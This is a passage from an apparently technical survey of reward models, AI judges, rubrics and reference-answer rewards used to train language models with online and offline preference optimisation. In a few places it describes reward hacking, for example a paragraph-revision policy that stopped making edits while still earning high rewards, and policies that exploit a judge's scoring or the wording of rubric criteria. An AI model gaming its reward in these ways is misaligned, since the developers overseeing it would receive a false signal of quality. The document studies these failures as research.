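To save computation, the researchers sampled all the summaries once, before the "online" training started. Lanchantin and colleagues would call this offline training. The experiment shows that a reward model's labels on the policy's own responses can be more useful than the original human labels on other responses, but it doesn't test whether refreshing the responses during training helps.

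Nearly tripling the number of posts raised the smaller model's win rate by only half a point, so having more responses was not enough to explain the improvement. A mismatch between the stored responses and the policy was not enough to explain it either. When the fine-tuned model wrote all the stored summaries itself and GPT-4o labelled them, offline DPO reached 56.8%, and a round of training on new summaries from the resulting policy raised that to 65.2%.

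Swamy and colleagues' preferred explanation is that judging is often simpler than writing, as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving it. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a reward model can learn a simple standard that fits the human pairs. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that does well by that standard, which narrows the search without adding any information. Offline DPO has to search among all policies, including many that fit the pairs but follow no simple standard.

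A DPO policy is also a reward function, but it can't take the same shortcut because it has to assign a value to every possible next token. To do that, it must anticipate how the rest of the text might go, whereas a reward model only scores finished text. On new human preference pairs, the smaller reward model gave a likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.526 for a DPO policy used as a judge. Reward models much smaller than the policy were also nearly as good at picking the best of 25 summaries as reward models the same size as the policy, and larger ones were no better.

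If this explanation is right, online training should stop helping when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues created two such cases. In one, the model wrote summaries of only two words, and online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's words match those of a particular human summary. The model couldn't see that human summary, and a judge who knew it could write it out. Online training changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352.

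Neither result is decisive. The ROUGE-L result might only mean that a bad reward model doesn't help. Shortening the summaries makes them simpler to write, but it also greatly reduces the number of possible responses, so better coverage could also explain that result. The theory also implies that the gap should disappear with unlimited human data. In the first version of the paper, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as the researchers varied the amount of data, which suggests that they had far too little data to test this.

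### Is judging easier than writing in dialogue?

Swamy and colleagues ran no dialogue experiments. In summarisation, the judge can check whether the summary includes the main points of the original post, but it has no such source when judging a reply to a grieving user.

Some evidence suggests that dialogue is also easier to judge than to write. Online training had a large advantage on Tang and colleagues' helpfulness data, and PPO beat offline DPO in Xu and colleagues' dialogue tests. Ivison and colleagues gained little on chat from a much larger reward model, similar to the finding that small reward models are good enough for summaries. But this may not mean that real helpfulness is easy to judge. A small reward model might be enough because it has learned a shallow standard, such as a preference for long and confident replies, that the AI judge in the test shares.

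Chatbot Arena, which contains ordinary users' votes on open-ended conversations, provides some evidence against a large benefit from fresh responses. The gap between online and offline training was relatively small there, and imitating the better reply worked about as well offline as online. The theory predicts this if those votes are hard to learn. It could also mean that the winning replies were good enough to copy, which is closer to what Tang and colleagues suggest.

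Fresh responses probably help more with some qualities of a reply than with others. A reader can easily notice that a funeral speech is full of clichés or mentions the wrong parent, even if they couldn't write a good one. But whether the user wanted a draft or wanted to be asked about their father may depend on something they never wrote down. That missing information is like the hidden summary in the ROUGE-L test, because anyone who had it could choose the right kind of reply directly. People also disagree, and Swamy and colleagues note that combining their preferences can produce cycles that no single score can represent, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

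### What the explanations predict for subjective tasks

These explanations are compatible. A reward model may learn a useful standard from a limited set of pairs, and the policy may still need fresh responses to follow that standard closely without drifting too far. The reward model alone can't explain the gap that Lanchantin and colleagues found, so recent responses must have helped their policy learn more from the same reward model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) offers a reason, at least for a simplified class of policies. With large enough batches, each update makes the policy's own responses cover the target better, so the next batch is more informative.

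If coverage is the main problem, offline training should be especially risky for creative writing and advice, where good replies can differ greatly from anything in the stored pairs. Fresh responses should then help somewhat even if nobody scores them, as in HyPO. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) add that online training helps more when the responses with the highest rewards are outside the stored data. If the data already contains excellent replies, offline training may be enough.

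If fresh responses help mainly because judging is simpler than writing, online training should improve qualities that are easy to recognise, such as clarity or an appropriate tone. It should do much less for preferences that users don't express. Developers would need to collect more information from users to meet those preferences, whether they train offline or online.

The benefit of fresh responses depends on the reward model scoring them accurately. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the pairs used to train the preference model, and the online runs included no new labels to correct this.

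## How do reward models and AI judges stand in for ground truth?

When there is no answer key, developers train the policy against a network that imitates somebody's judgements. The network may return a number, write a grade, or compare several responses. For online training, it mainly has to rank the policy's responses to each prompt correctly. Its accuracy on stored responses does not reliably predict whether it will, and people often disagree about the correct ranking.

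### Scores and written grades

A reward model like InstructGPT's learns from pairs of responses that people have compared. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number without generating any text, so each call uses fairly little compute. A GRPO step with 32 prompts and 8 responses to each takes 256 calls. GRPO turns the scores into advantages by subtracting the average score of each prompt's responses, while DPO can use the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt as a preference pair.

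A reward model's score combines many qualities into one number. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that if most preferred responses in the data are detailed or polite, the reward model may reward detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant. A language model trained on that reward might then write a full page for someone who asked only for the first line of a funeral speech.

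An AI judge can work without extra training, relying on the language model's existing knowledge and a prompt that describes the task. Each call returns written reasoning and then a grade, and only the grade affects the policy. A judge takes as many calls as a reward model, but each call can generate thousands of tokens. Grades also tend to cluster. If the judge gives seven of the eight replies 8 out of 10, GRPO gets no signal about which of the seven is best.

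Some systems use the judge's token probabilities instead of having it write out an answer. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) used the difference between a judge's scores for "Yes" and "No", rescaled to between 0 and 1, as the reward for general chat. PPO with this reward raised a small Qwen model's score on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, from 4.7 to 6.4 out of 10, although another AI judge assigned those scores.

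### Comparisons and tournaments

A judge can also read two responses together and either pick the better one or grade each. This suits DPO, which needs only a preferred and a rejected response for each prompt. Judges often favour whichever response comes first, so trainers usually ask twice, swapping the order the second time. For 32 prompts with two responses each, that takes 64 calls.

GRPO needs a numerical reward for every response, which takes many more comparisons. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so judging each pair in both orders takes 56 calls per prompt, or 1,792 per step of 32 prompts. Each response's reward is its average grade or its share of wins. Comparing seven of the responses only with the eighth, chosen at random, reduces this to 14 calls per prompt.

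*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad et al., 2026), a Meta study, tested several of these options on 1,000 WildChat prompts. The same 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model served as both the starting policy and the judge.

| How the judge graded 8 responses | Judgements per prompt | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | none | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
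| One at a time | 8 | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Each against one random response | 14 | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| Every pair | 28 pairs, in both orders | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| Every group of three | 56 | 42.0 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

On all three measures, comparing every pair of responses was better than grading them one at a time. But the margins of error for creative writing are one to two points, so most of the differences between grading methods on that task could be noise.

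In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to get the benefit of comparisons with fewer calls. In the simplest version, eight responses enter a knockout tournament and earn a point for each round they win. The champion gets 3 points, the runner-up 2, the beaten semi-finalists 1 each and the other four none. Rescaling these scores to between 0 and 1 and applying GRPO's usual formula gives advantages of about 2.0 for the champion, 1.1 for the runner-up, 0.1 for each beaten semi-finalist and −0.8 for each of the other four.

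A good response can lose in the first round if it is drawn against the best one, so the researchers repeat the tournament with new draws and add up the points. Each tournament takes seven calls to the judge. The judge is a language model with no special training, and it follows a rubric for each prompt.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research reports and tested it on a benchmark of such tasks. After one pass through the data, running three tournaments per prompt gave a score of 52.3 and took 68 hours of training. Comparing every pair of reports gave 46.3 and took 89 hours, while methods that graded reports one at a time averaged 39.0 and took 11 hours. Even a single tournament per prompt took 60 hours, although it used fewer judge calls than separate grading, probably because the judge had to read two long reports in each call and each round had to wait for the previous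 one to finish.

The tournament method's advantage over ordinary comparisons is uncertain. With four tournaments it scored 46.3, six points lower than with three, and nearly all the results come from single runs. The same Qwen model also judged the reports in both training and the test. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by a team that includes several of the same researchers, compared the methods on chat and writing benchmarks. The tournament method averaged 57.8, below the 61.5 for comparing every pair and not far above the 56.1 for the best method that graded responses separately. Both papers' results support comparing responses to the same prompt, but they differ on whether a tournament is a good way to do it.

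Tournament rewards are relative, so they run from 0 to 1 even if all eight replies are terrible or nearly identical. Yang and colleagues warn that the reward curve therefore can't show whether the policy is improving.

### Why scores from different prompts may not compare

Suppose a Bradley–Terry reward model scores two replies about the funeral speech 2.1 and 2.5, and two limericks 6.0 and 6.3. We can't conclude that the limericks are better, because the model would fit its training data equally well if they scored 1.0 and 1.3. In general, if r(x, y) fits the preference data, so does

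r(x, y) + c(x)

for any function c that depends on the prompt alone, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, explains.

GRPO removes the per-prompt offset c(x) by subtracting the group's average score, and the offset also cancels in DPO. PPO depends on its value function to learn the offset for each prompt. The offset causes trouble when developers compare scores across prompts, for example by keeping the highest-scoring 30% of a large data set for fine-tuning.

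*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured what happens in that case. It used six reward models to pick the best 30% of 1,512 responses to 378 prompts. People had rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The chosen responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, versus 2.83 for a random choice. Subtracting from each response's score the average score of other responses to the same prompt removed the offsets and left the order within each prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the chosen responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

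So the offsets carry useful information, even though Bradley–Terry training does nothing to make them meaningful. The largest loss was for a model trained on preference pairs. A reward model seems to learn something about which prompts tend to get good responses, but developers can't rely on this.

GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt, so training a reward model to match the average human rating for each prompt may not help it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained some reward models to match this average and others to ignore it. The models trained to match it selected better data across prompts, but those trained to ignore it were slightly better at ranking responses within a prompt (76.1% against 75.3% for the larger models).

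### Calibrated judges

A judge is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies. Of the responses it scores at 0.8, about 80% should be correct. Scores with this property are comparable across prompts, and they show how sure the judge is. If a judge gives two replies 0.55 and 0.45, the gap is a ninth of what it would be with 0.95 and 0.05, so GRPO makes a much smaller update. (Dividing by the standard deviation would remove this difference.)

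Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested a judge of this kind built by their company, FuturixAI. It is a Qwen model with about 26 billion parameters and an added output layer that gives probabilities for a set of options. The judge reads a maths solution and gives the probability that the final answer is correct, without seeing the answer key. It answers twice with the options in different orders, and the trainer averages the results. A final step converts the average probability p into the reward:

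r = σ( a · log( p / (1 − p) ) + b )

The researchers fitted a and b to 1,024 solutions by other models, each already marked right or wrong, and kept both numbers fixed during training. They then trained a small Qwen policy with GRPO, changing only the reward.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| (Before training) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Token probabilities from a judge built on the same Qwen model | 75.5% |
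| FuturixAI's judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

A judge without the answers did as well as the answer key. It also stayed fairly well calibrated on the policy's own solutions, with scores off by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for the other judge.

The experiment gives little evidence that calibration itself improves training, though. Both judges went through the same calibration step, and the 1.3-point difference between their policies was within the margin of error. As long as a is positive, the conversion can change the size of the gaps between responses to a prompt but not their order.

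Calibration can also fail when the problems change. On problems the starting policy mostly got wrong, the judge gave solutions an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy trained on those problems still improved, but finished 1.2 points behind one trained with the answer key, a gap that could be due to chance.

A judge's confidence in a maths solution can be calibrated against whether the solution is correct. Subjective tasks, such as writing a funeral speech, have no such fact, and the nearest equivalent is a prediction about which reply people will prefer. If a judge gives one reply a 70% chance of beating another, about 70% of readers should prefer it. Checking this requires several people's opinions on the same pair. Agnihotri and Kapoor did not test dialogue.

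### Larger judges and more accurate ones

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied judges for creative writing, which has no answer key. They started with 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit and treated the story with more votes as the better one. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to predict which story got more votes and was right on 79% of new pairs. They called this model Gold and used it as the ground truth for the rest of the study.

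Gold labelled about 21,800 more pairs, which the researchers used to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges learned to name the better story immediately, while others learned through GRPO to reason in writing before choosing. Each judge then supplied the preferences for online DPO, and Gold compared stories from the resulting policies. The researchers converted Gold's choices into Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

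Larger judges generally produced better policies. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges that answered immediately, replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the policy's rating from 1,467 to 1,630. At those ratings, Gold would prefer stories from the policy trained with the larger judge about 72% of the time. Across all runs with judges that answered immediately, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of about 136 points, and doubling the policy's size with a gain of about 176. The pattern was less regular for judges that reasoned first, and the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

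Judges larger than the policy were still useful, although in the summarisation experiments by Swamy and colleagues, a reward model larger than the policy brought no further benefit. Fiction may be harder to judge than a summary, but Raychev and colleagues caution that parameter counts don't show how hard judging is compared with writing.

A judge's accuracy was a worse guide than its size to how good a policy it would train. At every size, the judges that reasoned before answering agreed with Gold more often on held-out pairs. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judge that answered immediately trained the policy with the higher peak rating. More training also raised one judge's accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3%, but it trained a worse policy afterward.

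One likely reason is that the accuracy test used stories written by people, while the judges compared stories written by a policy that kept changing. Which pairs a judge gets wrong also matters, because DPO changes the policy more for some pairs than for others. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore change the policy in different ways. Raychev and colleagues didn't measure how much either factor contributed.

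The result may also depend on Gold, which answers immediately and belongs to the same Qwen family as the other judges. When a different Qwen model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the policy trained by an immediate-answer judge 42 times, close to an even split. No person rated the stories. In one of the runs Gold rated highly, 94% of the stories had the same opening line, so a high rating doesn't mean readers would enjoy the collection.

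Ivison and colleagues also found that training with a more accurate reward model did not produce a better chat policy. Developers can use held-out accuracy to rule out very poor judges, but to choose between good ones they need to compare policies trained with each.

### What "on-policy" means for a judge

In Meta's study, Aggarwal and colleagues recommend "on-policy training" of the judge, which means training it on responses from the policy they plan to train. They sampled 16 solutions to each maths problem from that policy, and a larger model marked them right or wrong. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge to predict those marks, using GRPO with a reward of 1 for a match, before they began training the policy itself.

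The judge learned from the starting policy's responses, and the recipe does not retrain it as the policy changes, so its training is closer to offline training on well-chosen data than to online training.

The choice of data did seem to matter. The policy's average on five maths competitions was 35.2% before training.

| Judge used to train the policy | Policy's average afterwards |
|---|---|
| Best reward model that returns only a number | 36.1% |
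| Qwen judge with no special training | 41.9% |
| Same judge, trained on a weaker Llama model's solutions | 41.1% |
| Same judge, trained on a stronger Qwen model's solutions | 40.4% |
| Same judge, trained on the policy's solutions | 43.4% |

All three trained judges improved on held-out solutions of the kind they had trained on, but only training on the policy's own solutions helped the policy. Even then, the table shows the policy gaining only 1.5 points, which could be luck because competitions like these have few problems. Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues report in *RLLM*, a separate write-up of the same study, that the judge's accuracy rose much more, from 70% to 81%. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge trained the same way hardly improved, going from 56.6% to 56.9%.

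These results are all for maths. For chat, Meta used only the untrained 1.7-billion-parameter judge described earlier and left judge training to future work. When the policy wrote out its reasoning, training with that judge produced higher scores than training with either of the two reward models on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard's hard prompts. On creative writing, the policy trained with Athene-RM-8B, a reward model that returns only a number, scored 15.8 against 14.7 for the one trained with the judge, a difference within the margin of error. A small model grading its own replies can evidently compete with a specialised reward model, at least when another AI judge scores the benchmarks.

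### Whose judgement the policy learns

In the creative writing study, the policy learned from a small judge, which learned from Gold, which learned from the votes of Reddit users. InstructGPT's reward model learned from about 40 contractors. Meta's chat judge had no human examples for the task. It was prompted to pick the response that better follows the user's instructions and is of higher quality, but the prompt doesn't define quality. Each of these rewards reflects the taste of particular people or of a particular model, which may not match that of the chatbot's users.

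Those people also disagree with one another, which limits how accurate any judge can be. OpenAI's contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so even a judge that always sided with the majority would match an individual contractor's choice at most 84% of the time.

A 73% agreement rate between contractors can come from different kinds of disagreement. They might split 84 to 16 on every pair, perhaps because anyone can make a careless choice. Or they might agree completely on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, perhaps because they want different things. Averaging more opinions brings the reward closer to a shared standard in the first case, but in the second, more than half of the pairs have no shared standard.

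A single score treats both cases alike, and training can then make the policy give the majority's preferred reply almost every time, even when the majority is modest. Suppose 60% of grieving users want a draft of the speech and 40% would rather talk about their father first. A Bradley–Terry model that fits these preferences scores the draft 0.41 higher. If the reference policy offers each reply half the time, the best policy under the KL-regularised objective with β = 0.1 offers the draft about 98% of the time. The 40% who wanted to talk first almost never get that reply, even though the reward model predicts the overall preferences perfectly.

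A more accurate or better calibrated judge would not fix this, because the score already matched the average across users. The judge would need information about the individual user, or the policy would need to respond with a clarifying question.

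## How do rubrics and reference answers turn a judgement into a reward?

A rubric breaks one broad judgement, such as whether a reply is good, into narrower ones, and the reward is a weighted sum of the marks. If a good answer exists, the trainer can instead use it as a reference and reward the policy for reasoning that makes that answer more probable or for including its main points. Both approaches have worked in medicine, science and instruction following, where people mostly agree about what a response should contain. There is little evidence that they work for dialogue.

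### From criteria to a number

The term "rubric" comes from educational testing, as *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* notes, and a rubric for a language model works much like an examiner's mark scheme. Doctors or other experts can write the criteria, but *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the cost of writing medical rubrics by hand as prohibitive. Developers therefore often have a language model write a separate rubric for each prompt, sometimes giving it a good answer to work from.

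For the user whose father died on Tuesday, a rubric might look like this.

| Criterion | Weight | One reply's result |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the death before giving any advice | 5 | Met |
| Helps with the first line of the speech | 3 | Not met |
| Stays under 200 words | 2 | Met |
| Pitfall: tells the user how they ought to feel | −4 | Avoided |

An AI judge reads the reply and decides whether it meets each criterion, though some criteria, such as a word limit, don't need a judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a program marks the criteria it can check against a known target, and a judge marks only those that require understanding language.

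Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combine the marks with this formula:

r(x, y) = Σ w_j · c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j

Here c_j is 1 if the reply meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, w_j is the criterion's weight, and both sums run over the whole rubric. Pitfalls are worded as things to avoid, so a reply that avoids the one in the table meets that criterion and earns its 4 points. The total weight is 5 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 14. The reply in the table earns 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 points, for a reward of 11/14, or about 0.79. If it also told the user to be strong for the family, it would earn 7 points, for a reward of 0.5.

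*MetaRubric* (2026) uses the opposite convention, in which a reply "meets" a pitfall by committing it and the weight stays negative. Dividing by the 10 positive points would then give the same two replies 0.7 and 0.3. Both conventions rank the replies to a prompt in the same order, and GRPO computes identical advantages from them if it divides by the standard deviation. Mixing them up is a serious mistake, because if the judge marks "met" for avoiding the pitfall and the trainer applies a weight of −4, the reply that lectures the user gets the higher reward.

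The reward can't be read as a percentage of quality, because a blank reply would get 6/14, or 0.43, for staying under 200 words and not lecturing. This does no harm in GRPO, which uses only the differences in reward between replies to the same prompt. For the same reason, a criterion that every sampled reply meets has no effect on the update. Methods such as *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) and *EvoRubric* (2026) revise the criteria during training.

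A weighted sum also lets a reply make up for a fault by meeting other criteria. A reply that meets all three positive criteria but tells the user how to feel gets 10/14, more than the 9/14 for one that responds to the death and avoids the pitfall but meets no other criterion. Developers who consider a fault unacceptable need a larger penalty or a rule that rejects the reply outright.

The judge can also read the whole rubric and give one overall mark, usually from 1 to 10, without any fixed formula. For 16 replies to a prompt and seven or eight criteria, this takes 16 judgements, compared with around 120 when each criterion is marked separately.

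### Rubrics for medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested both ways of marking with online training. They collected about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 scientific ones, each with a reference answer. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones, both using the reference answers. The rubrics averaged about 7.5 criteria, and the model that wrote each rubric labelled its criteria as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. For separate marking, they turned those labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively.

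One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The two criteria with the most weight require the right formula and a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents. A judge can check both almost mechanically, but can't check most criteria for a condolence letter that way.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a base model. It wrote 16 responses to each question, GPT-4o-mini judged them, and GRPO did the rest. The researchers compared the rubric rewards with three simpler ones:

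- an overall mark from the judge with no rubric
- an overall mark from the judge after comparing the response with the reference answer
- separate marks on a generic rubric that was the same for every question

In the best method, the judge received the rubric and gave one overall mark. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the resulting policy scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than one trained on the judge's unaided mark. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, it scored up to 7% higher. Adding up separate marks worked less well overall, and Gunjal and colleagues suggest that fixed weights can be brittle. The generic rubric did worse than rubrics written for each question because it missed what particular questions required.

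GPT-4o-mini was also the judge for HealthBench, so some of the 31% may come from the policy learning which answers that judge scores highly. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but harder to explain this way, since that test has an answer key.

A second experiment separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

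| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers, no reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Overall mark, judge has no aids | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Overall mark, judge sees a rubric written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Overall mark, judge sees a rubric written from a reference | 35.9% |
| Overall mark, judge sees a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

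Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and showing it a rubric written without one raised it by 8.1. That 0.3-point difference is too small to support Gunjal and colleagues' description of even their weakest rubric as significantly better than the reference answer. The clear improvement came from rubrics that drew on a reference answer or on human expertise. A rubric seems to help partly because it specifies which parts of a good answer matter.

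The weights mattered surprisingly little. In a related set of runs, the full rubrics gave a score of 37.2%, compared with 38.8% without the labels and 34.9% with only the essential criteria. Covering more aspects of the answer was therefore more useful than ranking them.

Removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because a language model has trouble predicting which mistakes a policy will make. The wording of the pitfalls may be another reason. Their scientific example describes what a good answer avoids, as their convention requires, but their medical example, "Does not mention the risks", describes the fault itself. A judge that took this literally would mark the criterion as met when a response left out the risks.

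### One criterion or several

Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifiable reward is a special case of their formula. In this case, the rubric has one criterion with a weight of 1, and c is a program that compares the response with the known answer. The reward is then 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, as in RLVR.

More criteria give the policy more to learn from. The funeral rubric can produce 13 different rewards, while an answer checker produces two. Even if none of 16 replies would pass a single overall test, a rubric can still reward the ones that meet some of its criteria.

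However, the equivalence holds only for the formula. Unlike a program that compares two numbers, a judge that decides whether a reply "responds to the death" can mistakenly reward a policy for satisfying the wording of a criterion without doing what its writer intended.

### Checklists and offline training

Rubrics can also be used in offline training. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took 130,000 instructions from WildChat and had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each.

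The model wrote better checklists when it was first given several responses of varying quality and listed the ways a response could fail. It gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. In early trials, policies sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so the researchers added one item to every checklist, requiring a direct answer in a suitable tone.

The starting policy then wrote two responses to each instruction. For every checklist item, the large Qwen model gave each response 25 scores between 0 and 100, and the researchers averaged them. If a program could also check the item, its result counted for half of the item's score. The response with the higher weighted average over all items was treated as the better one. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one item and ran DPO on them entirely offline.

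They also labelled pairs with Skywork, a 27-billion-parameter reward model, and with the same Qwen judge, which gave an overall mark without a checklist. InFoBench and FollowBench test whether responses follow detailed instructions.

| Source of the DPO preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench, all constraints met | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
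| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Qwen judge, overall mark | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen judge and programs, checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The last two rows are the most informative comparison because they use the same judge. Without a checklist, training on the judge's preferences made the policy slightly worse on all four tests. One example suggests why. When the judge scored two Spanish translations of a short greeting without the checklist, it gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. With the checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0.

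The claim in the paper's title holds for following instructions. Checklists were the only source of preferences that improved results on all four tests in the table and on IFEval. But Skywork did better on the two general chat benchmarks, by half a point on Arena-Hard and by more than four on AlpacaEval. A reward model may pick up qualities of a conversational reply that nobody would think to put on a checklist, or its scores may agree more closely with the test judge's.

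Checklist scores also predicted human preferences less accurately than Skywork did on RewardBench, despite producing a better policy for detailed instructions.

On an eight-GPU machine, producing the scores took 92 hours and training a model on them took about 3 hours. Using 5 scores per item instead of 25 cut the scoring time to 40 hours and kept much of the benefit. Online training would need new scores at every step. Viswanathan and colleagues left online policy-gradient training to future work, so their results show that rubrics suit offline training, but not whether online training would have made better use of the same checklists.

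### Kimi K2's self-critique

The Chinese company Moonshot used rubrics online for creative writing and open-ended questions. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that acts as both policy and judge. It writes several responses to a prompt, then ranks them by using a set of rubrics to compare them in pairs, without adding up any weights. Before reinforcement learning began, Moonshot fine-tuned the model on preference data to prepare it for judging.

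Three core rubrics describe what Moonshot wants from its assistant: clarity and relevance, conversational fluency, and an objective tone without flattery. Two more rules, meant to prevent reward hacking, forbid the assistant from opening with praise for the user or explaining why its response is good. Moonshot's staff also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. Moonshot can make a rubric mandatory, but otherwise the model sets its weight.

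To keep the judge accurate, Moonshot continually updates it during training using the policy's responses to tasks with verifiable rewards. Bai and colleagues argue that this also grounds the model's subjective judgements. Practice at recognising correct code or mathematics plausibly makes a model a more careful judge in general, but it's less obvious that it would help the model recognise a kind reply.

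The core rubrics can favour different responses. For the grieving user, conversational fluency might favour asking about the father, while clarity might favour a finished opening line. Because the weights are implicit, nobody can look up which rubric counted more.

Bai and colleagues also warn that their rubrics may favour confident answers. The rules discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong", and the clarity rubric rewards a single definite answer when the user has to make a choice. If the user asks whether to mention their father's drinking in the speech, a plain "no" could score higher than a reply that sets out both sides and includes a caveat about not knowing the family.

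Kimi K2 did well on open-ended tasks. An AI judge gave it a win rate of 85% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, and in July 2025 it ranked fifth on a public leaderboard after more than 3,000 blind votes from users. Human votes are better evidence than an AI judge's scores, but they reflect the whole model, including its pre-training and other rewards, so they can't show how much the self-critique contributed.

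### The probability of a reference answer

A reference answer can also provide a reward without a judge. The policy writes out its reasoning, and the trainer then measures the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer after that reasoning. The reward is based on this probability because good reasoning should make a good answer more likely.

Write t for the reasoning and y_ref for the reference. The reward is

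r(x, t) = log π( y_ref | x, t )

Suppose the reference has a probability of 0.2 after one piece of reasoning and 0.05 after another. The rewards are −1.61 and −3.00, so the advantages are about +0.69 and −0.69, and training makes the first piece of reasoning more likely. The reward depends only on the reasoning and the reference, so the answer the policy would have written next doesn't affect it.

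Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, derive this reward from the goal of making the reference more probable overall. That probability is an average over all the reasoning the policy might produce, and an inequality due to the mathematician Johan Jensen relates it to the reward:

log π( y_ref | x ) = log E( π( y_ref | x, t ) ) ≥ E( log π( y_ref | x, t ) )

In the example, the left side is log 0.125 = −2.08 and the right side is −2.30. Raising the average reward therefore raises a lower bound on the left side, which is what the researchers want to increase. Their method, JEPO, tightens the bound by averaging the probabilities of several samples before taking the logarithm. It also adds a supervised term that trains the policy to write the reference after its own reasoning.

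This method is similar to RLVR. If a checker accepts only an exact copy of the reference, its expected reward equals the probability of the reference, so both methods have the same best policy. On a standard set of maths problems, JEPO reached about the same test accuracy as RLVR without using an answer checker. For mathematical proofs, which have no short answer to check, it made unseen reference proofs more probable than supervised fine-tuning did. That result is weaker because nobody checked the proofs that the trained models would write themselves.

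In a long reference, the reasoning barely affects the probability of most tokens. If good reasoning raises the probability of 4 tokens by 0.5 each in a 200-token reference, the average probability rises by only 0.01, which noise in the other 196 can easily hide. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (DRO; Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving more weight to the tokens whose probability varies most between different pieces of reasoning.

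DRO also uses rubrics, but as a gate instead of a reward. A group of responses affects the policy only if at least one of them meets each essential criterion and the highest-scoring ones meet most of the criteria. Xu and colleagues added the gate because a model they trained to revise scientific paragraphs sometimes stopped making changes and still earned high rewards. Adding the rubric marks to the reward did not prevent this, because a group of useless responses could still update the policy.

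With the full method, the policy's revisions won 63.7% of comparisons with the starting model's revisions. Using rubrics as an ordinary reward gave 55.9%. The quality of the reference also mattered. Replacing the human revisions with ones by Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced DRO's win rate to 57.4%.

### Checkable pieces of a reference

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns a reference answer into checks that a program can run. Before training, a language model lists the key points of the reference and picks out short keywords for each, which together make up about 15% of the text. It also writes small programs that check style, such as length and formatting. During training, the reward is the average of a content score and a style score, and no judge or reward model has to run.

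The content score depends on which keywords a response contains and in what order. Suppose the keywords for one point are "harbour", "boat" and "storm", and a response uses them in the order "boat", "harbour", "storm". The longest sequence the two orders share has two words, so the score for that point is 2/3. The researchers used three references per prompt and took the best match for each point, which allows some variety.

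They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 open-ended prompts, with reference answers written by GPT-4o-mini. One of the alternatives was a rubric reward modelled on Gunjal and colleagues' version, so the experiment also compares rubrics with a reward model in online training.

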